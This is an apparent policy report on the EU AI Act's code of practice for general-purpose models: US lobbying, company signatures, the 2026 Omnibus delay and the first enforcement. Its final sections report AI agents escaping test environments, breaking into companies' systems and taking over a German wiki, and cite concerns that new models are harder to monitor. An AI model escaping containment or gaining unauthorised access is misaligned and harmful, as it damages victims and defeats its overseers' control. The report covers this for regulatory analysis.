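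It is harder to argue that the AI Act's rules for models discriminate against American companies, because the rules apply equally to European providers such as Mistral AI. The stricter duties affect American companies more because they develop many of the most capable models. A rule can still be unfair in its effects, but US officials would need to show that a European developer with an equally capable model would get better treatment.

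In the third argument, the associations warned that Chinese competitors will gain ground if foreign rules slow American developers, particularly if countries such as Brazil copy the EU. Chatham House also expects the code to have a global impact, since other governments often borrow from EU regulation, but it considers this one of the code's strengths. Within the EU, however, the AI Act gives Chinese developers no advantage over American ones, because both must meet the same duties to sell there.

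The Commission holds that the EU has the right to regulate its own market and that foreign companies doing business there must follow its laws. After the Google fine, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that businesses in the EU "have the right to compete fairly". Commission vice-president Teresa Ribera argued that the best products should succeed on their merits, not because they belong to the company that runs the search engine.

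These were defences of the DMA, which is about competition. The case for the AI Act is mainly about safety and rights. The Commission could also tell the US government that the code is voluntary and no American company had to sign it, though this reply is weaker than it sounds because the Act still applies to companies that don't sign.

The US and the EU also define trade barriers differently. US officials look at how a rule affects American companies, while the Commission looks at whether it treats foreign and European companies alike. When American companies dominate a market, US officials can therefore see a strict but even-handed rule as a barrier while the Commission sees it as ordinary regulation. More evidence about the rule's cost would not resolve that disagreement.

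### Did the pressure change the code?

The Commission refused the US government's largest request. It ruled out a "stop the clock" on the AI Act (King & Spalding, 2025), and the duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 as planned. But in 2026 the EU postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems.

The effect on the text is harder to judge. The drafters published the third draft on 11 March, a day before the associations' letter and several weeks before the Mission's, so neither letter can explain why that draft made checks for large-scale discrimination optional or relaxed the rules on third-party training data. Vance's speech and Trump's memorandum came early enough to have influenced it, but mentioned neither clause.

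After the Mission's letter, the drafters removed the measure on third-party data and loosened the duty to publish safety information, which fits the requests for less prescription and more protection of trade secrets. But they also made most of the copyright commitments firmer and required companies to consider risks to fundamental rights. Those changes are hard to explain if the US government was dictating the text. It may have influenced some clauses, or stopped the drafters from restoring more of what they had cut.

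The delay has attracted more suspicion, because the Commission missed the deadline of 2 May about a week after news of the letter broke. There are at least four explanations:

| Explanation | Who offered it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Participants asked for more time | An AI Office official | Most participants could no longer comment formally after March |
| The drafters wasted months on proposals outside the Act's scope | CCIA | CCIA had its own reasons to criticise those proposals |
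| US officials and companies pressed for changes | Implied by the timing, and by critics of the lobbying | Drafting was already behind schedule before the letter |
| European governments had doubts of their own | Implied by calls from some of them for a pause | Those calls were mostly about the AI Act as a whole |

In *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, an AI Office official told Kroet that the Commission had received "a number of requests" to keep the consultations open for longer. The official had not noticed any change in American companies' attitude since Trump took office. That may be accurate, but it concerns the companies' behaviour in the drafting process, not pressure from the US government.

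Part of the delay clearly had earlier causes. The third draft came out nearly a month late, so even if each later step had taken as long as planned, the final code would have missed its deadline by about four weeks without any letter. The code was ten weeks late, which leaves about six weeks to explain.

The official's explanation plausibly accounts for the first part of the delay, since longer consultations on the early drafts would have delayed the third draft. It is less convincing for the rest, because any consultation after March was open only to some participants. If Nemitz and Oueslati are right about the Commission's private meetings with leading US companies, "longer consultation" and "US pressure" may refer to the same events.

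Some European governments also wanted more time. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* reports that the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a formal pause in the AI Act, describing the rules as confusing without common standards. A Czech deputy minister argued that companies needed breathing space. The AI Office's head, Lucilla Sioli, insisted that the August date would stand. Both governments had domestic companies to worry about and did not need American encouragement to seek a delay, but the US Mission had sent its letter to several European governments, so domestic and American pressure may have overlapped.

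Four kinds of documents could help to separate these explanations:

- The requests for more time would show who had asked and when. Requests from writers' groups and small developers before April would support the Commission, while requests from large US companies after April would make its explanation look like a polite name for lobbying.
- The drafters' internal timetable would show whether they had a finished text by early May. If they did, someone probably held it back for political reasons.
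- The Commission's reply to the US Mission would show whether it had offered changes or extra time.
- The unpublished versions from April to July would show which clauses changed after the letter, and whether those changes matched the five American requests more closely than requests from others.

On current evidence, US pressure plausibly contributed to the second half of the delay. The evidence that it changed particular clauses is weaker than the evidence for Google and Microsoft's lobbying on the discrimination clause.

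### The position in late 2026

Trump's public position on AI had become less clear by the autumn of 2026. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

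The two remarks are compatible if "guardrails" means light or voluntary measures. They do not suggest that the US government had come to accept the AI Act, whose penalties and market restrictions would surely count as robust regulation.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections that month, helped by voters' concerns about AI and data centres. EU leaders hoped this would make a global agreement on AI more likely, according to a Financial Times article that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The leaders had so far failed to win Trump over. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said working with Congress was a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

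Virkkunen argued that AI incidents often cross borders and are likely to happen again, citing the hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents. This argument may persuade American politicians more easily than an appeal to EU law, because it presents the problem as a shared danger. Several campaign groups and researchers have urged EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

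Congress can hold hearings and pass laws, but the president conducts foreign policy and decides whether to start negotiations. Even with a friendlier Congress, the EU would need the agreement of an administration that had refused to sign the statement in Paris and still opposed "any form of robust regulation".

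## Why AI companies signed or refused the code

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that when the Commission released the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that companies had a choice. But the AI Act applied to companies whether or not they signed, so refusing also had disadvantages.

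### Who has signed

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories, plus xAI for a single chapter.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed, with no opt-out listed | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, ServiceNow, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
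| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Absent, with no known public explanation | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

Some of the 21 companies may not have signed the safety chapter. A provider that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk can choose whether to sign it, and the list does not show whether the smaller companies did.

The large developers have not changed their positions since August 2025. The original list, reposted by ciplawyer.cn (2025), included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and showed xAI as a partial signatory. The changes were among smaller signatories. Kroet (2025) put the number of first signatories at 26, and the European Commission listed 28 by April 2026 but only 21 by 1 August 2026. Eight little-known signatories, including Lawise, Cyber Institute and Virtuo Turing, were no longer listed,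 and AI Studio Delta had joined.

The Commission does not appear to have explained the departures. The eight may have withdrawn because the Commission's power to impose fines was about to take effect. Or the Commission may have concluded that they did not develop general-purpose models, since only current or future providers of such models can sign.

The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories. One possible reason is that Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, and the Act's exception for open-source models without systemic risk makes the transparency chapter less useful to some of them. This would not explain why they did not sign the copyright chapter either.

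### What companies asked for and how they decided

Companies had made very different demands before they had to decide:

| Company | Earlier request or complaint | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Make discrimination an optional risk; lighten the copyright duties and outside testing | Discrimination left the mandatory list; the copyright result was mixed; outside testing stayed | Signed |
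| Microsoft | Make discrimination an optional risk; lighten the copyright duties | As for Google | Signed |
| OpenAI | Simpler and more uniform rules, especially for start-ups | Hard to judge, because the request was so general | Signed |
| Anthropic | Rules that make developers document how they assess and reduce risks | Largely met, though companies need publish only summaries | Signed |
| Mistral AI | A two-year delay of the AI Act | The Commission declined | Signed |
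| xAI | No public request known | – | Signed one chapter |
| Meta | Remove measures that went beyond the Act | Outside testing and most copyright measures stayed | Refused |

A company's success in the drafting is a poor predictor of whether it signed. Google and Meta had both complained that the code went further than the Act, but only Meta refused. Mistral AI was among the European companies that asked for the two-year delay, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. The request failed, but Mistral still signed. It does not seem to have published its reasons.

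Google signed the code while still objecting to parts of it. It wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version "comes closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals than where it began". It remained worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets. Google and the US government had made much the same complaints about the drafts. Google evidently thought signing a text it disliked was better than not signing.

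Anthropic was more positive. It argued that the code's mandatory safety frameworks build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage risks as its models become more capable. Anthropic also praised flexible standards and wanted industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum to keep developing methods for testing models.

OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* likewise described the code as reinforcing things the company already did, such as publishing reports on the risks of its new models. But much of the announcement was about business. OpenAI used it to launch a European programme that included data centres, school projects and partnerships with governments, and noted that EU countries were among its top markets. A company that hopes to sell to European governments has a reason to sign the code that has little to do with its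 wording.

These two statements are consistent with the middle strategy described earlier, in which a company welcomes rules that resemble its existing practice. They do not prove that either company followed that strategy, because the drafters had openly started from developers' existing frameworks and the code would have resembled those frameworks in any case.

Microsoft said the least. Foo (2025) reported in *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought the company would probably sign but said "we need to read the documents". Smith welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry, which campaign groups had complained about, but did not praise any measure in the code.

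xAI treated the chapters separately. The company said that it supported AI safety, but called other parts of the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and its copyright provisions an over-reach, according to Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*.

Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also argued that it would "throttle" the development of advanced models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them. A group of 45 European businesses shared this concern. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, also quoted him as saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI".

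Copyright alone cannot explain Meta's decision. The Commission had by then confirmed, as MLex pointed out, that signatories could opt out of individual chapters. Meta could therefore have signed only part of the code, as xAI did two weeks later. Either it objected to the safety chapter as well, or it saw too little benefit in a partial signature. It may also have wanted to make a political point. In 2024 Meta had declined to join the AI Pact, an earlier set of voluntary pledges linked to the Act. About 100 companies signed it, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission’s AI Pact*.

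The companies wrote all these statements for the public, and a company that signed because it expected lenient treatment is unlikely to say so. It therefore helps to consider what each company stood to lose by signing or refusing.

### Comparing the costs

A company that considers only cost will sign if:

*cost of the code's measures + expected fine as a signatory*

is less than

*cost of its own measures + cost of proving that they suffice + cost of extra scrutiny + expected fine as a refuser.*

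The maximum fine for a large company is 3% of worldwide turnover, whether or not it has signed the code. But the Act's rules on these fines, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 101*, require the Commission to take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets the amount.

Refusing to sign can also make a fine more likely. Companies that refuse may receive more information requests, and Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer.

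The following numbers are invented. A developer has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, so its maximum fine is €300 million. It expects a 1% chance per year of a €200 million fine if it signs, and a 5% chance of a €300 million fine if it refuses. Under weak enforcement, it expects the Commission to make a fifth as many extra requests and to be a fifth as likely to fine it.

| Invented annual cost, € million | Sign, strict enforcement | Refuse, strict enforcement | Sign, weak enforcement | Refuse, weak enforcement |
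|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, copyright and documentation measures | 30 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Proving that its own measures suffice | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Extra information requests and model access | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Expected fine | 2 | 15 | 0.4 | 3 |
| **Total** | **32** | **41** | **30.4** | **24.2** |

The developer saves €9 million by signing if enforcement is strict, but saves €6.2 million by refusing if enforcement is weak, even though the code and the Act are the same in both cases. The two options cost the same when enforcement is a little over half as strong as in the strict case.

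Suppose a competitor already does most of what the code requires. Following the code would cost it only €8 million extra, and keeping its current measures would cost nothing extra. Under weak enforcement, signing would cost this company €8.4 million and refusing €9.2 million, so it would still sign. This may be why OpenAI and Anthropic, which stressed how much they already did, were more willing to sign than Meta was.

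Companies can opt out of individual chapters, so they can make this comparison for each one. xAI's decision makes sense if it found the safety chapter easy to comply with and the copyright chapter burdensome.

The calculation leaves out several things. Signatories sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to help apply the code consistently, so signing gives a company some say in what the measures mean in practice. A company may also care about its customers, its staff or its relations with Washington. The leniency that the European Commission promised signatories for the first year was worth little, because it could not fine anyone during that year. In the summer of 2025, nobody knew how strictly the Commission would enforce the rules from August 2026.

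### The power to refuse

The Commission needed signatures from a few companies much more than from the rest. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all refused, the AI Office would have had to judge each company's own methods, and the code would have covered few of the models its safety chapter was written for. The departure of eight small signatories from the list in 2026 had no such effect.

The leading developers could use the threat of refusing to sign as leverage before the text was final. In the invented example with strict enforcement, the drafters could have added measures costing almost €9 million before the developer preferred to refuse. With weak enforcement, they would have had to cut the cost of the code by more than €6 million to win the developer's signature. A company that expects weak enforcement can therefore demand more from the drafters. It can also exaggerate, because the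 drafters do not know its true costs and cannot easily tell whether its threat to refuse is a bluff.

The companies made no public promises until they had seen the final text. A day after publication, Meta and Google had not decided whether to sign and OpenAI was studying the document, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. OpenAI later announced that it would sign, "subject to the current version being formally approved" by the AI Board. This condition would have left OpenAI free to change its mind if the national governments on the Board had asked for a stricter text.

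The Commission was trying to attract signatures. Vice-president Henna Virkkunen invited all providers to join a code that she described as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", the IAPP reported. This was an odd way to recommend rules for a potentially dangerous technology, but it made sense because the code was voluntary and needed signatories.

The Commission also let companies opt out of parts of the code when signing, according to MLex. Developers had asked for this, PYMNTS reported, while many in the creative industries feared that signatories would drop the copyright chapter. On the published list, only xAI has dropped that chapter, so the fear has mostly proved wrong. Other developers may still have been able to make a credible threat to drop it, but they could not use that threat to change the chapter because the drafters had already finished the text.

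None of this proves that a threat not to sign changed any particular clause. Nemitz and Oueslati alleged that the Commission diluted the text because it wanted signatures, and the incentives made that plausible. But many developers could have signed either because the code was weak enough to please them or because the law was strong enough to deter them from refusing.

### Why refusal has limits

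The AI Act binds even companies that refuse to sign the code, which is the main limit on their bargaining power. Meta avoided the code's specific promises but must still meet the legal duties behind them. If developers had blocked the code altogether, the Commission might have imposed common rules instead.

A single company's threat also becomes less effective as its competitors sign. OpenAI and Mistral AI had announced that they would sign before Meta refused, so the Commission already had the support of an American and a European developer. The leading developers would have had to refuse together to make the code fail, which is difficult when some of them expect to gain from signing.

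Companies that declined to sign a US agreement did not have to prove that they met its goals by other means, because no law required it. Meta, which refused the EU code, must do so in Europe. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly pitched the agreement to Trump and then drafted it, Stan (2026) wrote in *‘This is a start’*. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the EU code, attended the meeting but did not sign the US agreement.

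The limit depends on enforcement. If the Commission rarely checks on companies that refuse the code, the Act will legally bind them but place little burden on them, and developers will have more power when the code is next revised.

### The code on labelling AI-generated content

In June 2026 the Commission published a second code under the AI Act, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content. It attracted far more signatories. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, just before the Act's labelling duties began to apply, and the European Commission (2026) counted 266 on 18 November. (The figure of "more than 180" in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes transparency on AI content with landmark labelling Code* refers to stakeholders who contributed to the drafting.)

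This code has two sections. The first is for companies that provide AI systems and explains how to mark generated images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. The second is for "deployers", the organisations that use such systems, and explains how to visibly label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. By November, 103 organisations had signed the first section and 219 the second, with 56 signing both.

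The two codes' totals are not comparable, because very few companies develop general-purpose models, while any business that publishes AI-generated images might want to sign the labelling code. The labelling code's signatories include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. Some companies that sell marking and detection tools have also signed, although the legal duty does not apply to them and they stand to gain if more content carries marks. Local offices can sign separately, so seven offices of the advertising agency McCann and seven of Universal Media count as 14 of the 266 signatories.

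The high number of signatories shows that many organisations wanted a recognised way to comply and did not find the commitments prohibitive. About half of the July signatories were small, recent companies, which is evidence against the idea that only large firms can afford to join. The code may also be especially useful to businesses that operate in several countries, because the Commission presents it as a way to demonstrate compliance whichever authority supervises them.

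But the count does not show what share of the organisations with labelling duties have signed, or whether the signatories label their content properly. It also does not measure how strict the code is, since a very easy code would probably attract even more signatures. And it counts a local advertising office the same as OpenAI. Amazon and xAI have not signed, and the absence of xAI, whose Grok chatbot generates images, could matter more than the signatures of dozens of small deployers.

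Meta did sign the labelling code, so it does not reject every European code on AI. It may have found this one easier to follow, and OpenAI's reasons suggest why that might be. In *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI said it had been attaching information about origin to its images since 2024 and now also added watermarks. It asked that the code remain flexible enough to reflect the limits of current techniques, because information about origin can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or changes a file's format.

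Counting signatures would be less informative than measuring what share of AI-generated content comes from signatories' systems and how much of that content still carries a detectable mark when it reaches the public. For the code on general-purpose models, the equivalent measures would be the share of the most capable models on the EU market that it covers and what new practices their developers have adopted since signing.

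## What the EU delayed and what it enforced in 2026

The benefit of signing the EU code depended on how strictly the Commission would enforce the AI Act from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the AI Omnibus took effect. It postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, but left the duties for general-purpose models in place. The Commission first used its new powers over model providers within a month, but by early December it had publicly done no more than ask questions.

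### How the AI Omnibus became law

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, when preparations for the high-risk rules were well behind schedule. In this first version, the length of the delay depended on when technical standards and other support for companies were ready, but the rules would apply to most systems by December 2027 at the latest.

On 28 April 2026, negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission failed to reach a deal. They announced one on 7 May, although the law firm Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026) dates it to 6 May. The text that the European Parliament (2026) adopted on 16 June replaced amendments it had passed in March. The Council adopted it on 29 June. The EU published the law on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it entered into force three days later, less than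 a week before the first high-risk rules would have started to apply.

| Subject | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | Rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Rules apply from 2 August 2027 | Rules apply from 2 August 2028 |
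| AI in machinery | Covered by the AI Act and by machinery law | Largely exempt from the AI Act |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | Required from 2 August 2026 | Required from 2 December 2026 |
| Staff training in AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level of knowledge | Companies must take measures to support it |
| AI that generates intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No explicit ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
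| General-purpose models | Duties apply from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | No change to these duties or dates |

The relief for machinery is permanent. An annex to the AI Act lists EU product safety laws in two sections. AI in products under Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products under Section B, the Act mostly does not apply directly, and the EU is supposed to write similar requirements into each product's own law "in due course". The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid overlapping rules, as the explainer *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. An industrial robot manufacturer now deals mainly with one law instead of two, but the EU still has to update that law for AI.

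Manufacturers of other products, such as medical devices and toys, got a smaller concession. The Commission may waive individual requirements of the AI Act for these products if their sector's safety law already protects people equally well. The legislators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. Software that only makes a machine more efficient or convenient no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger someone.

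One of the drafters' arguments for taking discrimination off the EU code's list of mandatory risks was that companies further down the chain should answer for their own applications. The delay also weakens this argument, because the high-risk duties for companies that build recruitment software now start sixteen months later than planned. Until then, discrimination law still applies to employers, but the AI Act's specific checks on the software do not.

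### Four explanations for the delay

The Omnibus could reflect a practical problem, pressure from one of two industries, or pressure from Washington. Each cause would likely produce relief in a different place.

| Explanation | Where one would expect relief | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Missing technical standards | Rules that companies need standards to follow | Good for the new dates, poor for the permanent exemptions |
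| European industry and the German government | Machinery and other manufactured products | Good for machinery, but the German government's role is unproven |
| Large technology companies | General-purpose models | Poor, apart from some smaller concessions |
| US pressure | The whole Act, or the rules that affect American developers most | Poor |

In the recitals to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on late standards for high-risk systems. They wrote that the national authorities and the arrangements for checking products were also late, and that this had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Legislators have an interest in giving a technical reason for a political decision, but the pattern of delays supports their explanation. Providers of general-purpose models, whose dates did not move, already had the EU code to follow while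 they waited for a standard, but makers of high-risk systems, whose dates were delayed, had no equivalent.

However, late standards can justify only a postponement. They do not explain why the legislators permanently removed machinery from the Act's direct scope or relaxed the duty to train staff, which had applied since February 2025 and needed no standard. The explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI* states that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, which is true of the dates but overlooks the training duty. The final text also loosened the link to standards by replacing the Commission's conditional delay with fixed dates. Companies will therefore have until December 2027 even if the standards are ready early that year, and the rules will start then even if the standards are late again.

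Pressure from European manufacturers explains the exemptions better. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a dispute over the list of regulated products held up a deal in April, so the treatment of manufactured goods was evidently central to the talks. Siemens, a German company with a large industrial business, had lobbied to narrow the AI Act. Germany also has one of Europe's biggest machinery industries, which gave its government a reason to want this exemption.

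Germany's reason for wanting the machinery exemption does not prove that its government secured it. In its best-known intervention on the Act, a 2023 joint paper with France and Italy, Germany opposed binding rules for foundation models, and the Omnibus left those rules unchanged. Germany's negotiating papers from the spring of 2026, or accounts from other governments, could show whether it insisted on the machinery exemption and whether others resisted.

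The Omnibus did not delay or weaken the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which large technology companies had fought over in the code. This suggests that those companies were not the main force behind it. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems developed by the same corporate group as the underlying model, and banned image generators that lack adequate safeguards against sexual abuse.

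These companies did benefit in some ways. Those that sell high-risk systems gain from the later dates, like other sellers, and those with image or text generators already on the market got four more months to add machine-readable marks. The end of formal approval for codes also suited companies that had refused to sign. Some companies may also welcome a single supervisor in Brussels instead of 27 national ones.

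The survival of the model duties does not show that the companies lacked influence. Those duties already applied when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and suspending a rule in force is harder than postponing a future one. The companies had also won concessions in the code, so they had less to gain from reopening the law.

US pressure explains this pattern least well. The US Mission had asked in April 2025 for a pause in the AI Act, and the Omnibus paused part of it. But the Mission's detailed objections were to the code, and the rules behind the code went ahead on time. Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation on 24 July 2026, after both institutions had adopted the Omnibus text. Earlier threats may have made the Commission more willing to amend a law it had refused to pause in 2025, but no published document links them to that decision.

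The most likely account combines the first two explanations. Late standards meant the EU needed an amendment with a firm deadline, and European manufacturers could obtain lasting relief in the same text. This would make the Omnibus a poor example of American developers capturing EU law. It may be a better example of influence by European industry, but judging that requires knowing what the manufacturers asked for and whether machinery law ends up protecting people as well as the AI Act would have.

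### The Commission's powers over model providers

The AI Office has had four powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as a sequence that becomes steadily more forceful:

1. Under Article 91, the office can request documents and information, such as technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on a model's risks.
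2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power if the information it has received is insufficient, or if its panel of scientific advisers warns of a systemic risk. The provider must give access to the model, which may include its source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can have the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
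4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it demands access or measures. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. EU competition authorities often settle cases similarly. Binding commitments can fix a problem faster than years of litigation, but negotiating them brings back private bargaining between the Commission and a large developer. Outsiders would need to see the commitments to judge whether they were adequate.

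For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the 3% limit is the higher one. Christoph puts the limit for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The percentage is lower than in the Digital Services Act (6%) or the EU's data protection law (4%). But the Commission imposes these fines itself, whereas enforcement of the data protection law depends on national authorities, some of which have too few staff or apply the law inconsistently.

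The power to evaluate models may make the most practical difference. In May 2026, the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model that could find and exploit security weaknesses, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, made the offer in a letter. At that time, a company could decide whether officials saw its model and on what terms, but now it risks a fine if it refuses a formal demand.

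### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler suggests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", implied. The office expected providers to have already worked out whether their models carried systemic risk, prepared their documentation, and either signed the code or found another way to meet the obligations covered by its three chapters. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

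Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he saw the office's methods at first hand. He described its approach before August as very cooperative. He also has clients to win among companies worried about enforcement. That is a reason to be careful with his view that the requests were demanding, but not to doubt the date or the title.

In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests and said they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies. Without the names, it is impossible to check one of the Commission's main promises about the code, that companies which refuse to sign can expect more questions than signatories. The promise has some force if Meta received a longer list of questions than Google, but if all the large developers received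 the same list, refusing to sign has so far brought less extra scrutiny than the Commission suggested.

Christoph argued in May that the office could start well by sending early requests to all signatories, because these would reveal gaps before the gaps became accepted practice. He thought waiting for a failure would suggest that the office meant only to react. The August requests partly matched his proposal, but by then there had also been failures for the office to react to.

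### The questions about safety incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI, which had signed the code, disclosed that AI agents running on its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Anthropic, also a signatory, disclosed at the end of the month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing.

Benifei, the Parliament's former negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from "a corporate blog" (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If that were true, it would be a serious failure of the reporting duty in Article 55.

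The Commission gave a different account. On 31 July it confirmed that it was in talks with both companies, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying that the two providers had told the Commission of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public". That article is unsigned, so it is weak evidence on its own, but Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the July incident under the AI Act. Benifei was therefore probably wrong about the Commission, though his complaint holds for the Parliament and the public, who had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

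In September, OpenAI filed an incident report about another case, in which its agents had taken over a German wiki. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that "we have seen many losses of control recently", according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Outside researchers discovered the takeover before OpenAI or the AI Office did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and a duty to report incidents cannot help with those a company has not noticed.

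The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests in the autumn. The Swiss news site Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) covered them on 12 October. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies had provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. It wanted to know:

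- how many incidents there had been;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices;
- what lay behind reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

Uuk takes this list from a Commission spokesperson's comments to the news outlet Rapporteur. The last question matters beyond the incidents because a company that cannot monitor its newest models may be unable to carry out the risk assessments it promised under the code.

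The next step may be a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

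| Power | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Requests for information | First requests on 24 August; further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn |
| Evaluation of a model | None announced |
| Required measures, including restriction or recall | None announced |
| Fines | None announced |

The Commission has not announced a finding that any provider broke the rules either.

Four months is too short to conclude that enforcement is weak. The Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but its early cases led to no fines in the first year. If the Commission opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic this winter, it will have moved at roughly the same pace. It has also used the Digital Services Act to investigate X over sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot, opening that case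 in January 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The Commission can use that Act against AI only when the AI is part of a large platform.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

A case over the summer's incidents would face a legal difficulty because the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Next Web explains that the duties in Article 55 apply once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the July break-in was an internal research model that it had never released.

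The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested getting round this by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. A company might answer that the exemption exists so that it can test a dangerous model before release, and that it cannot assess the risks without running the model. The Commission could reply that the exemption was meant for experiments that stay inside the laboratory, and that when an AI agent breaks into someone's systems, the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model was on sale.

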